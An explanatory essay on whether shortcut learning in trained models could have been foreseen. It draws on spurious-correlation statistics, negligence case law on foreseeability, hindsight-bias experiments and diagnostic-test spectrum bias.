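# Was shortcut learning foreseeable? What earlier knowledge of spurious correlations did and did not predict

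## What shortcut learning is, and the question of foresight

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to rely on cues that predict the right answer in the available data but fail elsewhere. A program that labels photographs of cows may respond to the grass, because most photographed cows stand in pastures, and then miss a cow on a beach. The term spread through machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive rules from examples, after Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped many such failures under it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Statisticians, psychologists and engineers had described similar failures for decades. How much of shortcut learning they could have predicted, and in what detail, is disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how developers train and test a model.

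### Training and the held-out test

Developers usually start with examples labelled with the right answer, such as pictures marked "star" or "moon". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step until the model's answers match the labels. A large enough model can score well on the training examples just by memorising them, so developers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished model on it.

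Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a score can support. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out examples, the test error is an average:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. If $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the formula gives the share of mistakes. Developers want to know the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average of $\ell$ over the whole population from which the examples came. The test error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the held-out examples played no part in training, are numerous enough, and are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same distribution. In an i.i.d.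 test, the training examples come from that distribution too.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain why this assumption matters so much. A model cannot distinguish a cause from a mere correlation. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, this does not harm the estimate, because every correlation that held in training also holds in the test.

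The same property prevents the test from revealing shortcuts. Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 test pictures right. Ordinary sampling theory puts its true accuracy within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure, but only for pictures collected in the same way.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Any trained model implements a decision rule, a way of getting from an input to an answer. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by sorting decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a model must tell stars from moons. The training set has 2,000 pictures of each, all 200 by 200 pixels. Every star is in the top right or bottom left quarter of its picture, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right.

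The outermost set contains all possible rules, most of them useless. For example, "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. Within that set are the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these work only on the training pictures. A lookup table of all 4,000, for instance, would be no help with a new picture. A model that has learned such a rule has overfitted.

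Some rules that fit the training data also pass an i.i.d. test. The toy problem has at least three such rules, which classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Shape is the intended rule, and it still works when a star moves or shrinks. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when conditions change in ways the intended rule would survive. To expose a shortcut, testers need an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

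The researchers trained a plain three-layer network in which every unit receives input from every pixel or every unit in the layer below. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and easily classified new ones with the same arrangement. On 2,000 test pictures in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level, because the network had learned to classify by location.

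They also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, on the same 4,000 pictures. Theirs then averaged the results over the whole picture, which discards most information about where anything was. It scored 100% on both the training pictures and the rearranged ones. That result rules out location as the cue, but an out-of-distribution test detects only the shortcuts that its particular change breaks. The network may still not have used shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars in both sets and counting white pixels would have worked as well.

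### Why the training pictures cannot settle the matter

The location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every training picture. Training compares answers with labels, so both rules score perfectly and the comparison gives no reason to prefer either. *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the paper's authors in the magazine The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to choose the rule a person would choose.

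More pictures of the same kind would not help. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, give a medical example in which a model uses chest X-rays from four hospitals to detect COVID-19. As the data grow, a feature associated with the disease only by chance, such as the number of ribs, loses its apparent value, but a hospital's watermark remains predictive because some of the hospitals really do treat more COVID-19 patients than others. In their view, only causal knowledge from outside the data can distinguish the watermark from a cloudy lung.

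When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on the rest of the set-up: the architecture, the measure of error that training minimises, and the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers. The two networks above learned different rules from identical pictures. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that standard training produces shortcuts even when the intended cue determines the label by itself and the shortcut adds no information, as with shape and location here. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, which cue a model uses depends on how reliably the cue predicts the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input.

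The word "intended" complicates the definition because it refers to people's purposes. Bell and Wang's literature survey, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), found that researchers judge whether a correlation is spurious by asking whether it serves their purpose, and seldom by the statistician's test of whether it is causal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of classifying water birds and land birds. Water in the background is a distraction if the aim is to classify a bird by its own features. The background becomes relevant, and the plumage a distraction, if the aim is to classify the bird by its habitat, even though the pictures and labels could be the same.

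Attempts to define shortcuts without the human element have problems too. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, but in use it must carry none. This definition is precise, but it excludes the star-and-moon example, where shape already determines the label completely and location adds no information. The looser definition by nested sets covers both that example and cases where the spurious part does add information. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still described the field as lacking a unified formal definition.

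### Overfitting, and correlations that a model ignores

Shortcuts differ greatly from overfitting in practice, though people often confuse the two. An i.i.d. test reveals overfitting but not a shortcut, and more data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting but leaves a shortcut in place. Writers also use the term "overfitting" inconsistently. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that complex models can "overfit spurious correlations". The blog post *train test split* (2025) reports that the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht counts "contextual overfitting", where the new data differ from the old, as one of three kinds of overfitting.

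An early statistician who warned that a model would "overfit" may have meant that it would memorise its training data. Held-out tests already caught memorisation, so a warning of that kind did not predict shortcuts. Overfitting was also the danger researchers watched for. Many worried that thousands of papers tuned to the same few test sets would produce models that worked only on those sets. Sculley and colleagues recall being deeply surprised when other researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, and found that the models kept nearly the same ranking.

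A shortcut also differs from a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a cue and the label that does not reflect the relation the model is meant to learn. The correlation is in the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it, which does not always happen. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, measured this with sound recordings. They trained classifiers to recognise a target sound, such as a dog, in clips where a second sound, such as a clock, always accompanied it. The clips of other sounds never contained the second sound. They then tested each classifier on target clips with and without the second sound. The score averages the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

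| Target sound | Companion in training | Score with companion | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

Four of the five classifiers had learned the companion sound, and the liquid classifier did little better than guessing when nobody was talking. The clock made no measurable difference to the dog classifier. With only 50 target clips each, the tests could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as the drop for liquids. All five correlations were perfect in the training data.

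A model can encode a cue without depending on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, examined a classifier of skin conditions. The acne patients in its data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, a patient's age could be estimated from its internal features to within about ten years, and it recognised acne less well in older people. To test whether reliance on age explained this unfairness, the researchers trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly. The unfairness did not vary significantly with the strength of the encoding (rank correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). The same procedure gave −0.668 on chest X-ray data in which they had deliberately exaggerated the link between age and disease, so the method can detect such a dependence when it is strong. Predicting that a dataset contains a misleading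 correlation is therefore not enough to predict that a model will rely on it.

### Old news or new?

Geirhos and colleagues wrote, "At a principal level, shortcut learning is not a novel phenomenon," and listed earlier names for it or for parts of it, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, the tank legend and the Clever Hans effect. Many readers still treated it as new. Two years later, Bellamy and colleagues called it a "recently identified" limitation, even though they work in epidemiology, a field with long experience of misleading correlations.

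One response is that anyone could have predicted shortcut learning without running an experiment. Training rewards whatever predicts the label. Every dataset is collected in a particular place, with particular equipment and habits, so it contains cues that come from the collection process and are unrelated to the task. Testing on more of the same data cannot distinguish a rule based on those cues from the rule the developers wanted. We should therefore expect failures outside the original conditions, and the list of older names suggests that many people did expect them.

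The opposite response is that shortcut learning is obvious only in hindsight. The star-and-moon example looks obvious because its designers planted the cue. Real data contain countless cues, and we cannot predict from the general argument which one a model will use, or even whether it will use any. The same pictures, for example, misled one network but not the other, and the clock had no effect. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) still treated the question of which correlations a network picks up during training as unresolved.

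Some cues would also have escaped any reasonable inspection. Sculley and colleagues describe a public competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings. The organisers carefully matched the average and spread of their synthetic signals to the real background, but their code generated the signals at a lower numerical precision, and the resulting tiny discrepancy was enough to separate the two classes. Bellamy and colleagues mention X-ray scanners that leave a manufacturer's signature invisible to the human eye.

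The tests give this second view some support, because someone had to suspect that the model relied on location before anyone could build a test that scrambled location. Those who think the failure was predictable can fairly reply that nobody needed to know which cue the model would use. Expecting that there would be one was reason enough to try the model on data from somewhere else.

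## What it means to call a failure foreseeable

Whether shortcut learning was foreseeable depends on what "foreseeable" means, and people use the word loosely, so both sides of this dispute can be right. Perhaps any competent person could have expected models to learn some shortcut, but nobody could have said which one.

### Foreseen, foreseeable and likely

A failure was foreseen if somebody expected it beforehand, which a dated paper or letter can settle. It was foreseeable if somebody could have expected it by reasoning well from the evidence available at the time, even if nobody did. A failure can also be foreseen without being foreseeable, when somebody guesses correctly without a good reason to believe the guess.

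A warning that a model may rely on the wrong cue doesn't give a probability. It therefore commits its author to much less than a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, which we can check by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast.

A complete claim that a failure was foreseeable must include who could have foreseen it, when, from what evidence and in what detail. A failure was foreseeable by a group of people at a given date if the evidence they had, or could have got with ordinary effort, was good reason to treat the failure, described in that detail, as a real possibility.

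Whether a failure was foreseeable can depend on whose knowledge counts and at what date, as it did in the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A deep dye in the phenol would probably have exposed the leak. Some hospitals already used one, and analytical chemists knew the method. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the court found that the anaesthetist had not been negligent, because British anaesthetists first learned of the danger from a textbook published in 1951.

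### In kind and in particular

Most disagreement about whether shortcuts were foreseeable is about how detailed a prediction has to be. A failure is foreseeable in kind if people could predict the general type of failure without saying which cue, dataset or model it would involve. It is foreseeable in particular if they could name the cue, the dataset or the situation before anyone found the failure. For example, "a medical model may learn something about how hospitals collect images" is a prediction in kind, while "this chest X-ray model will recognise which hospital took the picture" is a prediction in particular.

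It can be reasonable to be confident of the first sort of prediction and doubtful of every example of the second. Suppose a dataset contains 50 misleading cues, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming a shortcut. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

If a dataset contains 50 spurious cues and a model has an independent 5% chance of relying on each, a prediction that the model will use some shortcut will be right about 92% of the time, while a prediction that names one cue will be right only 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real cues are not independent, since a model that relies on one may have less use for another. Still, the gap can widen as the number of cues grows.

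A vague prediction is more likely to be true but less useful. "Something will go wrong" is true of almost every machine and helps nobody build a better one. Judges in negligence cases have had to decide how specific a prediction must be for an accident to count as foreseeable.

### Oil, lamps and molten cyanide

Under the law of negligence in Britain and much of the Commonwealth, people who carelessly cause harm must pay for it only if the harm was foreseeable. For forty years, English courts had instead made careless parties pay for every direct consequence, however surprising. The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from Australia that lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were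 welding, caught fire and did great damage.

The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but the Privy Council held that this minor damage could not make the operators liable for the fire. They could be liable only for harm "of such a kind" as a reasonable person should have foreseen before the event.

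That left open how much of the accident a person must be able to foresee. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. One of the lamps fell down the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child. Lord Reid called the lamp a "known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand very precise foresight, since accidents can happen in countless ways.

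Nine months later Lord Pearce helped decide *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (decided in 1963, cited as 1964) in the Court of Appeal, which ruled against a man injured at a factory. The factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Someone knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned people nearby. Experiments after the accident showed that at high temperatures such covers give off water, which turns to steam. Factories had used them for over twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

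The injured man's lawyer argued that burns from splashing were foreseeable and that an eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges instead treated the eruption as a different kind of accident with a new and unexpected cause. A sharp line between this case and the exploding lamp is hard to draw. In both cases the defendants knew that the liquid could burn people, and it did so in a way nobody expected. The event was foreseeable if we describe it as "burns from hot liquid" but not if we describe it as "an eruption caused by a chemical change in the cover". According to the case listing *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, in 2004 the Privy Council cast doubt on the decision.

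The trial judge in the cyanide case reasoned much like people who call shortcuts foreseeable. He said everyone knew that some substances explode in such heat, so the factory should have taken every precaution against dropping one in. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the whole purpose of the bath was to put things into it. You can know that some substances explode without knowing which ones, and the judge's rule would have made the factory liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked.

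Training has the same difficulty, because models work by using correlations, and a rule against using any that might mislead would prohibit training altogether. A general warning is more useful if it suggests a check. Dipping one of the covers in the bath under safe conditions would have revealed the danger, but after twenty years without trouble nobody had a reason to try. Developers can similarly test a model on data from other sources, and the dispute is largely about whether they had reason to do so.

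### Where the comparison with the law stops

A court deciding whether one party owes another money needs a yes or no answer, and it measures people against an ordinary careful member of their trade. A historian of ideas can say that statisticians were in a position to foresee a failure and engineers were not, or that the failure was partly foreseeable. Calling a failure foreseeable also doesn't have to mean blaming anyone for it.

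Courts also depend on the evidence that the parties choose to bring. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own claim, which the Privy Council decided in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* in 1966. This time the evidence showed that a ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The shipowners won, and the Privy Council treated as foreseeable the same fire that had been found unforeseeable in the wharf owners' earlier case. The wharf owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own manager had allowed welding to continue over the oil. The defendant could have replied that he should have foreseen the fire too, which could have defeated their claim.

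The later judgment also separates what is foreseeable from what is worth preventing. The judges compared the fire with an earlier case in which a cricket ball hit a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable, but the risk was so small that the club could reasonably ignore it. The risk of fire was also small, but stopping the oil spill would have cost nothing and there was no good reason to let it continue. For shortcuts, too, it matters both whether anyone could have thought of a precaution and how much money or effort it would have taken.

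### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Knowing now that models learn shortcuts can distort our view of what people could have known earlier. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. The classic evidence comes from three experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975.

In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, with a different outcome for each group. Only one of the four sentences was true.

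Fischhoff compared 24 reported outcomes across four events. In every case, people who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher average probability than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group of students, for example, the estimate for a British victory went from 33.8% to 57.2%.

Giving a higher estimate can be reasonable, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas. The mistake is to think that one would have known it without being told, and the other two experiments tested for this. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who had not known. Another 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome gave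 it 8.7 points more than those who did not.

In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A researcher's memory of having always expected shortcuts is therefore weaker evidence than something the researcher wrote at the time.

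Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. They also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments, which is closer to the question here, and found an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 across all the comparisons combined. The replication database FORRT, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed attempt from 2024 with a very similar design.

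There is also some doubt about how much hindsight bias affects scientists judging their own results. If it does affect them, researchers who write down their predictions in advance should be less prone to it. Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting conference posters how expected their results seemed. The answers were unrelated to whether they had registered their plans beforehand (r = −0.01), as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Blank's group concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias is a good reason to check claims of foreseeability against dated documents, but it does not show that such claims are false.

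### The warnings that came to nothing

Dated documents do not remove the problem, because somebody has to choose them. Fischhoff's students also rated how much each fact in the description had mattered, and the outcome they believed had happened changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

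Something similar can happen when a person reads old papers with a known failure in mind. A passing remark about backgrounds in photographs can seem like a prediction, and the other worries discussed around it can seem irrelevant. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." He writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his research was strongly influenced by her book, which examined how people later blamed American leaders for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

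Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about a technology and five come true. Someone who looks back from the five failures will find a warning for each and may conclude that the experts foresaw everything. But a developer at the time would have faced all 100 warnings, with no easy way to tell which five were right. To judge whether the failures were foreseeable, we need to know how many warnings there were, and we can't learn that by starting from the failures.

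Warnings that prove wrong are easily forgotten, and machine learning has at least one prominent example. Researchers feared that models were tuned too closely to their test sets, but tests on newly collected ImageNet images did not bear this out. A history that quotes the early warnings about dataset bias but omits this one makes the field look more far-sighted than it was. It is just as easy to make shortcuts look unforeseeable by quoting only the people who were surprised.

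### The argument in four premises

The argument that shortcut learning was foreseeable needs four premises:

1. People knew the mechanism. They understood that a rule fitted to data can rely on correlations peculiar to those data and then fail elsewhere.
2. The mechanism applied to deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, and nobody had good reason to think them exempt.
3. Practitioners had access to this knowledge. Those who built and tested models had come across it, or could have done so with ordinary effort.
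4. The knowledge was specific enough to act on. It pointed to a precaution that practitioners could take at reasonable cost.

If all four were true at some date, then from that date practitioners could have foreseen shortcut learning, at least as a general kind of failure, and done something about it. Each premise needs its own evidence. An old statistics textbook may prove that statisticians knew the mechanism, but not that engineers read it. Someone could also have accepted that older statistical models pick up misleading correlations but believed that networks that learn their own features would not.

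The last premise does not require anyone to have known which cue the model would use. A warning about the general kind of failure is enough to act on if a broad precaution exists, such as testing a medical model at a new hospital, and people have the resources to take it. The precaution need not catch every failure. A test at a new hospital can miss a model's reliance on scanner differences, for example, if that hospital uses the same scanners as the old one.

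### Four questions for an earlier warning

An old warning is evidence for these premises only if it predates the failure. Later editions and recollections do not count unless the original contained the same warning.

We should also ask how specific an earlier warning was, because an old warning can seem to cover more than it did. The Court of Appeal's decision in *White & Ors v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024) is an example. Thomas White used asbestos mats under Bunsen burners in a hospital laboratory from 1949 to 1960, and died in 2020 of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The Chief Inspector of Factories had described asbestos dust in industry as "highly dangerous" as early as 1938. But the trial judge found that White had been exposed to small amounts of dust for perhaps 12 minutes a day, a level that experts of the time would have considered trivial, and that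 researchers recognised the link with mesothelioma only in 1965. The family's claim failed at trial and on appeal. We should check just as carefully what early warnings about models, such as those about overfitting, covered.

The third question is who the audience was. In the Chesterfield case, the chemists' knowledge of dyes did not help patients whose anaesthetist had never heard of the method. The last question is whether anyone tested the warning. If someone built a model and showed that it failed in the predicted way, readers had much better reason to take the warning seriously than if it was only an opinion.

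The Sydney wharf manager's warning does well on three of the four. On the morning of 30 October 1951, two days before the fire, he saw the thick oil around the wharf, feared a fire and stopped the welding. He consulted the manager of the oil company's wharf, where the ship had been refuelling. After further consultation he was assured that it was safe to continue, and the welders went back to work.

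A quick test might not have helped him. That kind of oil is extremely hard to light in the open, so a flame held to a sample would probably have gone out and left him more confident. The fire most likely started when hot metal fell on flammable debris floating in the oil, and the debris burned long enough to light the oil. He would have needed a test that reproduced those conditions to discover the danger.

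## What statistics and clinical epidemiology already implied

The first premise, that people knew the mechanism, has the longest written record. Statisticians have used the phrase "spurious correlation" since 1897, but it originally had a much narrower meaning, so its age doesn't by itself establish the premise.

### From ratios of bones to third variables

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, introduced the phrase in a paper on measurements of organs, as a warning about ratios. His colleague George Udny Yule explains the problem in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook first published in 1911. Suppose someone measures three bones of the human skeleton and groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the lengths in a group have nothing to do with each other. Dividing the first two lengths by the third gives two ratios that are correlated, because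 a long third bone makes both ratios small and a short one makes both large. If $v_i$ is the standard deviation of the $i$-th length divided by its mean, the correlation between the ratios is approximately

$$\rho=\frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_3^2)(v_2^2+v_3^2)}}.$$

When the three values of $v$ are equal, this comes to 0.5. The correlation says nothing about skeletons and comes entirely from the division.

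Reference works can overstate how much Pearson foresaw in his 1897 paper. The entry *Spurious Correlation* in the International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science (2011) defines the term as a link between two variables that are both related to a third, omitted one, and dates the term to Pearson's paper. Its example is the statistician Jerzy Neyman's invented data on women, babies and storks in 50 counties. Pearson's common divisor is a third variable of a sort, but in that paper he did not warn about omitted causes in general.

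Pearson came much closer to the modern problem in 1899. In a passage quoted on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, he concluded that "a mixture of heterogeneous groups" will show some correlation even if none of the groups does by itself. For example, two hospitals might each X-ray 1,000 patients and print their own mark on every picture. At the first, 600 patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 100 do. Within either hospital, the mark doesn't help predict pneumonia because every picture has the same one. In the pooled data, predicting pneumonia whenever the first hospital's mark appears is right for 1,500 of the 2,000 patients, or 75%, while always predicting "healthy" is right for 65%. The watermark in Bellamy and colleagues' COVID-19 example became predictive in the same way.

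Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) described another source of misleading correlations. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the share of English marriages held in the Church of England both fell, with a correlation of 0.9512. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a coincidence were many millions to one. Yule thought it absurd to look for even an indirect cause, so he looked for an assumption of the test that the data violated. The test assumes that each observation is an independent random draw from the same population. Each year's marriage figures were close to the previous year's, so the 46 observations were not independent.

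To show how badly this could mislead, Yule drew two regular waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But a short stretch of each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation within that stretch is close to either +1 or −1, depending on where in the cycle the stretch falls. Yule was writing about time series, but in any dataset collected in one place over a few months, two variables can likewise be almost perfectly correlated even if that correlation is absent or reversed elsewhere.

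Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, argues that Yule could not complete the diagnosis because statisticians had not yet absorbed Fisher's 1922 notion of a parametric statistical model or the theory of random processes that Kolmogorov founded in 1933.

By the 1950s, students learned in their first statistics course that correlation does not prove causation. In *Spurious Correlation*, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1954) explained how to tell a genuine correlation from a spurious one. The investigator has to add further variables and make assumptions about how they are related. The correlation is genuine if the original two variables are causally connected in that wider system. More data on the original two variables is not enough. Bellamy and colleagues made essentially the same point about the watermark 68 years later.

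Machine-learning researchers have since changed the term's meaning again. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) begins with the statisticians' meaning, but its formal definition requires the misleading attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, so its strength should not determine whether it counts as spurious. Searching older texts for the phrase may therefore turn up work on different problems and miss relevant work that doesn't use it.

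### Confounding and selection

A confounder is a third factor tied to both the input and the label, like the hospital in the example above. Taking it into account can even reverse a relationship. In a numerical example from Spanos, an outcome $y$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$ and 0.7 with $x_2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. All three have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone rises by 0.5 for each unit of $x_1$. Once $x_2$ is in the model too, the coefficient of $x_1$ becomes

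$$\beta_1=\frac{0.5-0.7\times 0.8}{1-0.8^2}\approx-0.167.$$

Both models can satisfy all their statistical assumptions. Spanos separates this statistical adequacy from the question of whether a model includes the variables that matter. The simple model could pass all the usual checks and still predict in the wrong direction in a place where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were no longer correlated.

In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that the way cases enter a dataset can also create correlations. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has either disease and nobody else. Of the patients with the first disease, 10% also have the second. All the patients without the first disease have the second, because the hospital admits nobody who has neither. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that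 having one disease is strong evidence against having the other, even though the two are unrelated in the general population.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes sampling-induced correlations, such as this one, from world-induced correlations, which exist in the world itself. Better sampling can remove Berkson's correlation, but even a perfectly representative collection of bird photographs would mostly show water birds near water.

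### Why the best predictor follows the shortcut

Statisticians knew that data contain misleading correlations. A model does not have to rely on them, but a short calculation shows that doing so sometimes improves its predictions on similar data.

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and the model receives two cues that also take the values +1 and −1. The true cue $t$ agrees with the label 80% of the time. The shortcut cue $s$ agrees with it 95% of the time in training. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Bayes' rule then lets us multiply the odds from each cue, or add their logarithms:

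$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid t,s)}{P(y=-1\mid t,s)}=t\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}+s\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 1.39\,t+2.94\,s$$

The best prediction is +1 if this sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the same sign as $s$. The true cue can make the model more or less confident, but it can never change the answer. Counting 100 typical training cases shows why:

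| | Shortcut cue right | Shortcut cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True cue right | 76 | 4 |
| True cue wrong | 19 | 1 |

The cues disagree in 23 cases, and the shortcut is right in 19 of them. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 95% on an i.i.d. test, but 50% once the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time. A model that used only the true cue would score 80% in both settings.

The better-scoring model's confidence is also misleading. When the cues disagree, it assigns the shortcut's answer a probability of 83%, which is correct for the training conditions. In the new conditions, the cues disagree in half of all cases, and the shortcut's answer is right in only 20% of those.

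The learning here worked as intended. Developers asked for as few mistakes as possible on data like the training data, and following the shortcut produces the fewest. A developer who insisted on the true cue would score 15 points lower on the test everyone uses to compare models.

The result depends on the numbers. Two independent true cues of 80% each have a combined weight of 2.77, which is still less than the shortcut's, but three have a combined weight of 4.16 and can outweigh it when they agree. The British statistician I. J. Good was already calling such logarithms "weights of evidence" in 1950, and anyone who could follow him could have done this calculation. The result was therefore foreseeable by then, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

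### Diagnostic tests that disappointed

Doctors had seen diagnostic tests do well in early studies and badly afterwards. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1978). Their two examples were a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which doctors had hoped would detect bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

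"Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests" (1978) attributes part of the early optimism about diagnostic tests to two flaws in the studies. Some studies included too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is. In others, the people who read the test and the people who settled the true diagnosis did not work independently. If a doctor partly relies on the test to make the diagnosis, the test will seem to agree with it. A trained model can look better than it is for the same reason when its labels already reflect one of its inputs.

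A test's accuracy can vary with the range of patients, which is now called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. In the example, one study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic. The test correctly identified 97% of the infected patients (its sensitivity) and 97% of the others (its specificity). A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

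If 10% of the doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study, but a 50% chance according to the second. A doctor who trusted the first study would prescribe many more useless antibiotics than expected.

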